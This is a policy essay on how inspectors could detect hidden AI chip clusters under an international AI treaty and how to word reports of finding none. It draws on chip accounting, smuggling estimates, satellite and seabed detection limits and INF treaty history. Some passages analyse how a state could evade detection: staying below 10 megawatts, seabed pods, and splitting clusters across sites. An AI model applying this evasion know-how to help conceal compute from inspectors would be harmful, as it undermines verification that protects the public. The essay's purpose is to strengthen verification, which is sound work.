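One approach is to count the chips that factories have made and subtract those with a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, take their figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and identifies the owners of 15.7 million. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this remainder is probably traceable too, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

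The remainder limits the size of a hidden cluster but doesn't show how likely it is that one exists. The chips may have been miscounted, or the untraced ones may belong to universities and small firms that nobody has asked. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be only 0.5 percent of the total, which is probably smaller than the error in the production figures, so the accounts would look much the same with or without it.

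Verifiers can now trace 78 percent of all chips to an owner. They would have to trace about 99.5 percent to rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips by counting alone. If only a million chips were untraced, the traced share would be about 95 percent. An agreement could adopt a target like this, which makes the number of untraced chips more useful for planning than for judging whether anyone is cheating.

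The limit also assumes that traced chips are where their owners say they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the chips. A company that openly owns 200,000 chips could keep 50,000 of them in an unreported building, and all 200,000 would still count as traced. Something like this may already have happened. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's check of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000.

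### What can be seen from outside

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment usually reveals what it is. Koopmanschap and Barten compare data centers of different sizes with the ordinary buildings around them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
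| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

The largest of the three would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and the smallest in a 12-metre shipping container. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would look odd.

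Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts and may fail below that. They acknowledge that they have only one analysis, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centers. It found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The program could still miss large sites outside the sample. If the sample had 30 large sites, a program that misses one in ten would find all 30 about 4 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

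They also assume here that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Their warning that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents "with full confidence" does allow for deliberate concealment, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. In their conclusion, they write only that hidden facilities of these sizes "cannot be ruled out". A minister who read just the conclusion could easily think that a search for 100,000 H100-equivalents is hopeless, whereas the longer passage shows that it is worth doing, but not how often it would succeed.

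Electricity records have a similar limit. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts (a 70 percent interval), which is probably an undercount. Like data centers, cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, and the United States alone has at least 137. Inspectors could plausibly check a few thousand candidates. But at a tenth of a megawatt there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power.

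The threshold in H100-equivalents will also rise over time, because newer chips do more computation per watt. If the satellite detection limit stays at 10 megawatts, the compute that fits below it will grow each year.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling provides the best evidence of chips that actually went missing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

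Epoch AI estimates that about 530,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips have been smuggled. It first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these come from a single case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Epoch AI then lowered the total for allegations that may be false and raised it for undetected smuggling.

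Most of the uncertainty comes from a guess at the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI uses 25 percent as its middle value, partly because that is about the detection rate for tax evasion. Its main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. The estimated number of smuggled chips is ten times the number alleged if the share is 10 percent, and 1.25 times if it is 80 percent.

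The other method starts from the sellers in China. Reporters have found dozens of vendors, so Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 were operating in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market, for a total of about 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI averaged the two results, which narrowed the interval. That is reasonable to the extent that the two methods' errors differ. But both methods depend heavily on what journalists found, so they could be wrong in the same direction, and the true range may be somewhat wider than the published one.

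Other estimates mostly don't provide independent confirmation of Epoch AI's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work into 2025 and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI points out that its median lies within both of their intervals and that their medians lie within its own. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI modelled its count of sellers on the CNAS one, so a mistake by CNAS could have spread to all three. Part of the remaining gap arises because Epoch AI assumes that more of the 2025 chips were the newest models, which count for more H100-equivalents each.

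A minister could use Epoch AI's estimate more easily than most of the others, because it has a unit, a date, a range and a stated probability for the range. But Epoch AI slightly overstates its confidence when it calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, because its own interval leaves a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000. The chance that it exceeds 300,000 must therefore be a little under 95 percent, which an American analyst would call "very likely".

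Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden, though. Selling them isn't illegal inside China, and many may be running openly in ordinary data centers. If the Chinese government joined an agreement, it could declare them. For verifiers, the estimate mainly shows how many chips can leave a supply chain that a powerful government is trying to control. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that chips are still leaving, and uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace their routes through universities and transshipment hubs. Kondi also examined the ownership of a chip importer with $4.6 billion in purchases, the same sum that Epoch AI quotes for Megaspeed.

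### What a covert project could collect

An agreement that tracked every chip from the factory should leak less than export controls do. The most specific estimate of how much less comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and then delay it until 2040. The scenario recommends this plan without forecasting its adoption, but it does predict the plan's effects.

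In a passage quoted in online discussion of the plan, the project estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) if it began a year before the deal, without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The estimate assumes a competent Chinese effort and competent American enforcement.

The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range comes to roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. One branch gives the covert project 500,000, or a quarter of a percent of the world's compute. The scenario focuses mainly on the share because a project with that little is expected to advance far more slowly than everyone else. One reader objected that the absolute amount matters too, since a million H100-equivalents might be enough to build something dangerous however much other countries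 have.

The interval describes how much China could get if it tried. A minister could easily misread the 80 percent as the chance that China would try or that it is cheating. The word "unambiguous" also sets a high bar for detection. American agencies might have satellite images, an informant and a missing shipment that all point to a hidden project, and it would still count as undetected if each had some innocent explanation. The minister would need to know how often such a project would leave strong but disputable evidence, because that is when a government has to decide whether to confront the other side.

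The paper presents the range as a current best guess. Many of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it, and they remain substantially uncertain and think further work could improve the analysis considerably. This is useful to disclose, but it leaves unclear whether the interval covers their disagreement or only the uncertainty inside the model they settled on. If some of the team would have put the upper end at 5 percent, readers should know.

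### Thousands of small sites

A cheat could also try to avoid having a large site by spreading a training run over thousands of small clusters connected by the internet. Each would work on part of the data and share its results with the rest. The clusters could each stay below the registration limit proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its proposed agreement would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

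MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that extrapolates results from published experiments to larger networks. The simulator led MIRI to tighten the rule so that it also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this change nearly doubles the cost of cheating and requires cheaters to use five times as many sites.

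MIRI concludes that it is "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such a network secret. It gives no probability or time frame, so a minister can't tell whether secrecy would fail within months or within ten years. The British and NATO scales define the phrase differently, and MIRI was presumably using it in its everyday sense.

Its strongest reason is that the network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Suppose 400 technicians look after 20,000 sites. If each has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting the network, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 98 percent. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, it is 33 percent within one year and about 86 percent within five. The argument therefore depends on how willing people are to inform on a government that may be watching them, and a simulator of training runs can't measure that.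 These figures also assume that the technicians decide independently, which may be wrong, since one visible punishment could silence all of them.

MIRI also expects the parties to locate "a very large percentage" of existing chips at the start, leaving few for a cheater to hide. The network of 20,000 sites could contain at most 320,000 H100-equivalents, about 1.6 percent of today's stock. The parties would have to trace more than 98 percent of chips to rule out a network that large. Koopmanschap and Barten's remainder of a million would be enough for three such networks.

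Using ordinary phones and home computers would be harder still. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the largest successful decentralised training run has reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that run used specialised chips. It cites an estimate from *AI 2040* that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. The post concludes that not even the Chinese government could do this secretly, "so we're fine". That confidence is easy to defend for consumer devices, but it doesn't carry over to a network of unregistered AI chips, which would need far fewer machines.

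### A data center on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one hiding place in detail, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed. The cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, since the chips alone would need about 70 megawatts and the other equipment roughly the same amount. Each pod would use about eight times as much power as the one Microsoft ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020.

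Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Many repairs involve someone unplugging and reseating a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. A rich government could install many spare connections and accept long delays.

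Once the pods were running, a search from the surface would reveal very little. Teague and colleagues calculate that, in any current faster than about 0.17 metres per second, the pods would warm the sea surface by less than its temperature naturally varies. Their transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick this up, which is probably inside the country's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms make the same hum. Ordinary satellite images and radar can't detect the pods. Finding nothing in thermal images of a coast should therefore hardly change a reader's estimate.

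Construction would be easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables, and most broadcast their positions. Few shipyards can build large pressure vessels. Governments would have to be watching at the time, because a cable laid before the agreement came into force would leave nothing to see. The study's most useful advice for a minister is therefore that agencies would need to start tracking the ships before the negotiators finish.

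The study's overall judgment is harder to act on. Teague and colleagues call underwater data centers a "comparatively unlikely" way to cheat, relative to sites in mines or disguised as ordinary factories, and add that the residual risk is "non-zero". If the chance of a disguised factory is 40 percent, the chance of an underwater cluster could be 20 percent and still be comparatively unlikely. If the chance of a disguised factory is 1 percent, the chance of an underwater cluster might be 0.1 percent. The seabed is also unattractive partly because hiding a cluster on land is easier, which is not reassuring about hidden clusters in general. "Non-zero" adds no information because almost any risk is non-zero.

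### The estimates side by side

The table gives each amount as a share of the world's AI compute so that the estimates are easier to compare. For estimates of today's chips, the shares are based on a world stock of 20 to 22 million.

| Source | Amount | Share of world compute | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million chips | About 5% | The most that could be missing from the accounts |
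| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | About 1.3% to 7% | Chips already smuggled to China |
| AI Futures Project | About 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 0.1% to 1.4% | What China could divert around 2029 |
| MIRI | Up to 16 H100-equivalents at each of tens of thousands of sites | Not stated | A network that would probably come to light |
| Teague and colleagues | 100,000 H100-equivalents | About 0.5% | A seabed cluster that is possible but impractical |

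The amounts in the top three rows overlap a lot, but partly by coincidence, because the AI Futures Project assumes a world with about ten times as many chips. The shares overlap less. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval and the AI Futures Project an 80 percent one. Widening the second to 90 percent, assuming it has the usual lopsided shape for such estimates, gives roughly 0.07 to 2 percent, which overlaps Epoch AI's range only between about 1.3 and 2 percent.

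The estimates differ mostly because the two groups make different assumptions about enforcement. The AI Futures Project assumes a competent American effort under an agreement, while Epoch AI describes export controls as they have worked so far, covers more than one year, and includes smuggling that came to light. If roughly 250,000 of the alleged chips reached China, about 400,000 more, nearly 2 percent of the world's stock, arrived without any published evidence. A minister who expects enforcement to be no better than it is today should use a figure at or above the top of the AI Futures Project's range.

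There is more agreement about a cluster of a particular size. The chance that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is hidden in a country is the chance that the government decides to try, times the chance that it collects the chips if it tries, times the chance that the site stays secret if it has the chips.

Collecting the chips seems to be the easy part. The AI Futures Project gives a 10 percent chance that a competent Chinese effort would get fewer than about 200,000, which implies a chance above 90 percent of getting at least 100,000. Smugglers have almost certainly moved more than that already, and Koopmanschap and Barten's remainder is ten times as large. MIRI is the most optimistic about stopping cheating at this stage, because it assumes the parties will find nearly all existing chips at the start.

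All four groups think it would be hard to keep a large operation secret, but none of them gives a probability. Koopmanschap and Barten call hiding 100,000 "difficult". Teague and colleagues think governments would be much more likely than not to notice a seabed cluster during construction or maintenance, if they were watching. One author of *AI 2040* wrote that a covert project of 500,000 would very likely have come to light by 2040, but was less sure without new technology such as reliable lie detectors. These judgments could all mean a 90 percent chance of discovery, or one could mean 60 percent and another 99. They also cover different periods, and a cluster that takes ten years to find may have finished its work by then.

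None of the studies estimates how likely a government is to try. Suppose a minister puts that at 10 percent, the chance of collecting the chips at 90 percent, and the chance of staying secret for a year at 20 percent. The chance of an undiscovered cluster after a year is then 1.8 percent. If the chance of staying secret were 50 percent, it would be 4.5 percent, and if the chance of an attempt were also 30 percent, it would be 13.5 percent. The published research supports the 90 percent figure quite well, but it gives only qualitative support for the 20 percent and no estimate for the 10 percent, which is the minister's own judgment.

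## Writing the report that no hidden AI compute was found

The inspectors in the AI example have finished their six months in the country, found nothing, and must now report to the other governments. Their search would probably have detected a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents but could easily have missed one of 10,000. They have to convey both points to a minister who may spend two minutes reading the report.

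### Two drafts of one finding

A committee that wanted to go home might agree on this sentence:

> After a six-month inspection, we conclude with high confidence that no undeclared AI compute exists in the country.

No inspectorate could support a claim that no hidden AI compute exists. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, regards clusters of fewer than 8 H100-equivalents as effectively undetectable, because no known method would reliably find them all. Clusters that small can still matter. Scher cites a count in which about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known AI models were developed with less computing capacity than that.

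A sounder draft could use the illustrative figures for the same search, including the one-in-ten chance that the government deceived the inspectors. (The dates, the bases and the dissenter are invented too.)

> From 1 March to 31 August we looked for undeclared clusters of AI chips and found none. We searched the whole country except three military bases, which the government did not let us enter. The finding does not cover anything built since then. We had about an 81 percent chance of finding a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents if one existed, and about a 36 percent chance of finding one of 10,000. We make no claim about smaller clusters. Both figures include our guess of a one-in-ten chance that the government deceived us, and assume that a large cluster needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. A reader who put the chance of a cluster of 100,000 at 20 percent before the search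 should now put it at about 4.5 percent (almost no chance). For a cluster of 10,000, the same starting point leads to about 14 percent (very unlikely). The annex gives results for other starting points. Our evidence on large clusters is good because satellite images, electricity records and site visits all agreed, but our evidence on small ones is thin. One of our four team leaders thinks the 81 percent should be 60, because the electricity company had three weeks to prepare its records. We would look again if a shipment of chips went missing, or if someone ordered gas turbines for a site we could not explain. Entry to the three bases would do most to reduce the remaining doubt.

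Readers tend to make a particular mistake when any one of these parts is missing.

| What the inspectors state | The reading error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact proposition | Taking "we found none" to mean "there are none" |
| The territory and the period | Assuming that the finding covers everywhere and still holds |
| The smallest cluster covered | Applying a finding about a campus to a warehouse |
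| Access granted and refused | Mistaking a place nobody searched for a clean one |
| Detection probability by size | Judging the search by its length or cost |
| Assumptions | Treating a guess as a measurement |
| The probability as a number and a word | Reading "almost no chance" as 30 percent, or 81 percent as the chance that there is no cluster |
| The quality of the evidence | Giving a thin figure the same weight as a solid one |
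| Dissent | Mistaking a compromise for agreement |
| What would change the judgment | Treating the question as closed |

The three closed bases matter more than one would expect from so few sites. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a government with a large cluster would put it on one of them, and the inspectors would have only a 30 percent chance of noticing it there from outside. Their chance of finding a large cluster anywhere in the country is then about 66 percent. The reader who started with a 20 percent probability that the country had a hidden cluster ends at about 8 percent, which is "very unlikely" and no longer "almost no chance".

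Inspectors' own organisation may also refuse them permission to visit a site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposed agreement, which would allow up to 20 challenge inspections, or visits to suspected sites, a year in each country. Each inspection would need the consent of every member of an executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Inspectors working under that rule should list the visits they proposed and the council refused.

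A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit of 16. If inspectors use a search that is good at finding clusters that large, but leave the size out of their report, a minister could easily conclude that the country is keeping to the limit, when the search provides little evidence of that.

The detection probabilities need supporting evidence. Inspectors can't work them out from past searches, because nobody knows how many real clusters those searches missed. They could instead ask a cooperative government to hide ten mock clusters and see how many they find. If they find eight, their best estimate is 80 percent, but with only ten decoys the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls for joint tests of monitoring methods, with independent replication and confidence intervals, before governments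 settle into negotiating positions. Until someone runs those tests, a figure like 81 percent is mostly expert opinion, and the inspectors should say so in their report.

The dissent is in the draft because it changes the answer. With a detection probability of 60 percent, the reader who started at 20 percent ends at about 9 percent, which is again "very unlikely". A minister who knows about the dissent can ask the team leader about the electricity records, but would have no reason to ask if the inspectors had quietly averaged the four leaders' figures.

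Few people are likely to read the longer draft. Newspapers reported the 2007 estimate on Iran without the footnote that defined its key term, and they would probably drop most of this draft too. The inspectors should therefore put the main limit into a headline that people can quote by itself: "We found no undeclared AI clusters, and would probably have found a very large one, but could easily have missed one of 10,000 H100-equivalents." This is clumsier than "no undeclared AI compute exists", and someone who wants to mislead can still quote only half of it, but an honest reader in a hurry will get roughly the right idea.

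### Effective verification

No wording removes the doubt, so governments have to decide how much of it they can accept. The United States faced this question in 1987, when it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union banning both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A week later Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, gave a speech that appears in the CIA's declassified *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). Nitze said the treaty did not guarantee that the Soviets would be unable to hide a missile somewhere on their territory. Only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of that, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America.

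Nitze made the more modest claim that if the Soviets broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States would detect it in time to respond. This was what Reagan meant by "effective verification". The Carnegie Endowment (2020), an American think tank, restates the test as detecting cheating before the cheater gains a strategic advantage.

Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, traces the standard back to the 1970s, when officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it met much the same test. The Reagan administration thought that too lax and wanted to catch minor breaches as well, because a government that ignored them would suffer politically. Woolf finds that, in practice, officials who defended treaties before the Senate applied the two standards in quite similar ways. A study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded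 from almost 40 years of experience that a verification system could stay workable only if its standard was to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond.

Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" in the treaty's measures. He was confident only that the Soviets could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without the Americans having a "very real prospect" of getting "some indication" of it. A listener who remembered only "high confidence" might have thought he was vouching for Soviet compliance.

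The public learned less about what the intelligence agencies thought. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed more than 250 intelligence documents on the treaty, according to its *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989). It put its analysis in a classified 350-page report and gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee unclassified "key findings". The intelligence committee again gave the Senate its own assessment of the monitoring issues for the later START treaty, which limited long-range missiles. A report of this kind is most useful when it rates each restricted item separately, because readers can then see where someone would probably cheat.

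Press reports from early 1988, which the CIA kept in its file, show how far apart the agencies were on the number of Soviet SS-20 missiles, the most important type that the treaty banned. The Soviets declared 650. The CIA had estimated 550 to 600 and then moved to 700, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. If the Defense Intelligence Agency was right, the Soviets had left at least 350 missiles out of their declaration.

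Nitze argued that a secret stock of missiles would soon have little military value, because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the Americans noticing. This argument doesn't carry over to AI, because the owners of a hidden cluster can use it indoors at full strength from the first day, with no need to practise where outsiders could see them. An AI agreement would therefore have to rely much more on finding the cluster itself.

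It would also have to find the cluster quickly. MIRI's proposed agreement bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion a second, so 100,000 of them could pass the limit in about three hours. Passing it would not be a disaster in itself, because developers had already used about three times as much compute to train DeepSeek-V3, a public model. At full speed, the same cluster would need about 12 days to reach 100 times the limit and about four months to reach 1,000 times. If the chips averaged a third of their top speed, those times would be about five weeks and a year.

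A yearly inspection might therefore catch the largest of these runs in time but would almost certainly be too late for the others. If ministers think a five-week run could be dangerous, inspectors have to find the site while it is still being built. Daley points out that detecting a run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. The inspectors should therefore state how soon they expect to find a new cluster, as well as the chance of finding it at all.

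Evidence can't settle how large or how late a missed cluster may be before it counts as significant. Daley's example is the 1963 negotiation over a ban on all nuclear tests, in which Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. No seismologist had calculated either number. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes.

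### When "almost no chance" is too much

A minister who has decided which breaches matter still has to choose a response. The standard rule is to act when the probability of a loss, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of acting. Suppose a response would cost 400 million dollars and would certainly prevent the 10 billion dollar loss that a hidden cluster would cause. The minister should act if the chance of a hidden cluster is above 4 percent, which is 400 million divided by 10 billion.

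On the American scale, "almost no chance" covers 1 to 5 percent, and probabilities within that range can call for different decisions. A reader who put the probability of hidden compute at 20 percent before the inspections ends at 2.4 percent if the government could not have deceived the inspectors, and at 4.5 percent if there was a one-in-ten chance that it did. An analyst would use the same phrase for both, but the expected loss is 240 million dollars at 2.4 percent and 450 million at 4.5 percent, so the minister should save the money in the first case and spend it in the second.

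The phrase is equally unhelpful for any response that costs between a hundredth and a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, because the thresholds for those responses run from 1 to 5 percent. This is the strongest reason to print a number beside the phrase, and even an imprecise number is useful. From "probably between 3 and 6 percent", the minister could see that the decision is close and that a little more evidence might settle it.

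Most responses would prevent only part of the loss, so the chance of a hidden cluster has to be higher to justify them than if they prevented all of it. Repeating the same search would find about 43 percent of the large clusters the first one missed. At 400 million dollars, it would be worth doing only if the chance of a cluster were above about 9 percent. Visiting the three closed bases would probably cost much less and reveal more.

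The rule also separates disagreements about what the search showed from disagreements about how much damage a hidden cluster would do. If one minister expects $5 billion in damage and another expects $40 billion, their thresholds for the $400 million response are 8 percent and 1 percent. They can both accept the inspectors' report and still disagree about whether to respond, and another six months of inspections probably won't resolve that.

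The probability needed to justify acting depends partly on how much harm the action would do if the country were innocent. A public accusation could end the agreement, so it needs a far higher probability than a polite question does. Under MIRI's proposed text, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge a question and five days to explain. A probability of 4.5 percent is easily enough to justify asking.

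### Telling an evader where to hide

A government that intends to cheat will also read the report, and it would learn from the draft that a cluster of 10,000 has about a 64 percent chance of escaping notice. Keeping detection limits secret might seem the obvious precaution.

But the figures help a cheat less than one would expect. A government that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents could split them among ten sites of 10,000, but the inspectors would then have ten chances to find something. If the searches of the ten sites are independent of one another, and there is still a one-in-ten chance that a single deception hides them all, the inspectors have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. That is worse for the cheat than the 81 percent chance of discovery with a single large site. Splitting pays only for up to four sites, or 40,000 H100-equivalents. (If all the sites used the same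 good disguise, the searches would not be independent, and more sites might be safe.)

Inspectors can also deter cheating by disclosing their detection probability, and they lose some of that effect if they keep it secret. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states might monitor each other's data centers, adopts a rule from cryptography. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a detection probability of 81 percent, the penalty has to exceed about 1.2 times the gain, compared with about 2.8 times at 36 percent.

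Publishing the 36 percent is harder to defend, because a government that wants only 10,000 H100-equivalents would learn that it has a good chance of hiding them. Leaving the figure out wouldn't help, since a careful reader would notice which size was missing. The inspectors could publish rough bands, such as "more than three in four" for the large cluster and "less than half" for the small one, and put the exact figures and the methods behind them in a confidential annex. The bands would reveal little new information, because open research already reports that satellites may miss sites of about the smaller size.

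The Senate's classified report on the 1987 treaty, which had public key findings, is a precedent for this arrangement. But the Soviets never received the classified part, while an inspectorate's confidential annex would go to member governments, any of which might be planning to cheat. Under MIRI's proposed text, the agreement's technical body would pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, the two governments best able to build a secret cluster.

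Daley suggests giving sensitive tests to a panel that both sides trust or have cleared, which would protect the methods and release only the conclusions and the uncertainty ranges. A panel seems better than an annex for all members, at least for the details that would help an evader most, such as which warehouses the inspectors chose and why. But every other government would have to take the panel's word for the 81 percent. Decoy tests would help, because the panel could publish how many decoys the inspectors found without revealing how they found them.

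### Who supplies the starting probability

In the sound draft, the inspectors tell readers how to revise a probability and let them choose the starting value. Woolf describes a similar division in American practice, where monitoring and analysis produce a picture of what the other side is doing, and the decision about whether that picture amounts to compliance is essentially political. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes the same split in treaty paperwork, with the State Department formally assessing verification and the intelligence agencies usually assessing monitoring.

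MIRI's proposed agreement also has this division. The technical body collects declarations and inspection results, and the United States and China each separately judge compliance from that material and their own intelligence. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute, which they would need to make such a judgment.

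One objection is that governments will choose whatever starting probability suits their politics. They have certainly let the political climate affect it. Woolf recalls that American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s imagined elaborate ways for the Soviets to cheat. In 2002, Defense Secretary Rumsfeld told the Senate that a new arms treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had an interest in evading it. Both views may have been reasonable at the time, but inspectors can't settle such questions by looking at missile bases.

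Leaving the choice of starting probability to governments at least makes that choice easier to see. Suppose a government announces after the clean search that there is still a 30 percent chance of a cluster of 100,000. Anyone who accepts the inspectors' estimate that the search had an 81 percent chance of finding such a cluster can calculate that the government started at about 69 percent. Other governments can then ask why it was so suspicious before the inspectors arrived. It may have had an informant, or it may have wanted to leave the agreement anyway.

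A better objection is that most member states have no satellites and few spies. The United States and China would form their own judgments, and a small country would have to rely on one of theirs. The table of starting points in the annex helps such a country reason for itself, though it still has to pick a row. Several small states could share a group of analysts to help them choose. The inspectors could also offer a default, such as 10 percent for every country, provided they label it a convention and print the results for 5 and 20 percent beside it.

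Governments that pass tips to the inspectors may also count that evidence twice, by adding it to a result that already reflects it. The inspectors should therefore tell each government privately where they used its information.

### Pressure to certify

Governments that support an agreement would rather read "no undeclared AI compute exists" than a page of qualifications, and they may press the inspectors to write it. A press report in the CIA's file describes such pressure in January 1988, when the Defense Intelligence Agency's high count of SS-20s threatened to embarrass the administration. According to unnamed sources, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci asked the agency's director, Leonard Perroots, to lower the estimate. One source claimed that Perroots was told he could take the blame if the Senate rejected the treaty. Perroots reportedly refused because no new intelligence justified a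 change. The story comes from a single newspaper that was hostile to the treaty, so it may be exaggerated.

Fixed rules would make it harder to pressure inspectors. Before the first inspection, the inspectors could publish a list of what every report must contain, so that readers can see when something is left out. They could also give the panel their detection probabilities before each search begins. If the 36 percent for a small cluster has become 70 by the time the clean report appears, someone will ask why. Dissenting inspectors should write their own paragraphs, because a colleague who summarises a dissent will tend to soften it.

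Opponents of an agreement apply pressure in the other direction. Daley warns that whoever can present every hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable has the political advantage. A report that lists its own gaps gives such people plenty to quote, so some supporters will conclude that they can't risk being candid.

The 1987 treaty suggests that it isn't. Nitze admitted publicly before the Senate vote that the Soviets might hide a missile, and the Senate approved the treaty anyway. It helped that he could explain why a hidden missile would do the Soviets little good. AI inspectors would need an equally plain explanation of why missing a cluster of 10,000 is tolerable, if it is. If nobody can give one, the opponents have a point, and the negotiators should ask for a better search.

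Overstating the result also does more damage if it later proves wrong. If inspectors write that no large cluster exists and a defector then reveals one, every clean report they have issued about other countries becomes suspect. Had they reported a 4.5 percent chance of a large cluster, the miss would be bad luck and their method might still be credible.

### The tenth clean report

A search that finds nothing every year becomes routine. Ministers stop reading the reports, inspectors copy last year's text, and the inspected government learns when the satellite analysts are away. The Foreign Service Journal warns that governments that wrongly believe a threat is gone are unlikely to develop other tools against it.

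Inspectors can use the same wording every year while the remaining doubt grows. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a government starts a large hidden cluster, and each annual search has an independent 81 percent chance of finding one. After several clean years, the chance that a hidden cluster exists just after each report settles at about 0.5 percent. If the search gradually weakens until it has only a 40 percent chance of finding a cluster, the chance that one remains hidden rises to about 3 percent. In both situations, the inspectors can truthfully write that they found no undeclared clusters. Only the detection probability would show the change, and only if they recalculate it each year.

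The 1987 treaty also shows how long a government may have to stay alert. In ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)*, Coats reported that by late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of a missile that the treaty banned. He believed Moscow had wanted to keep the United States constrained while it quietly built the force. Nitze's high confidence may have been justified in 1988, but it was a judgment about the Soviet Union and the monitoring of that time.

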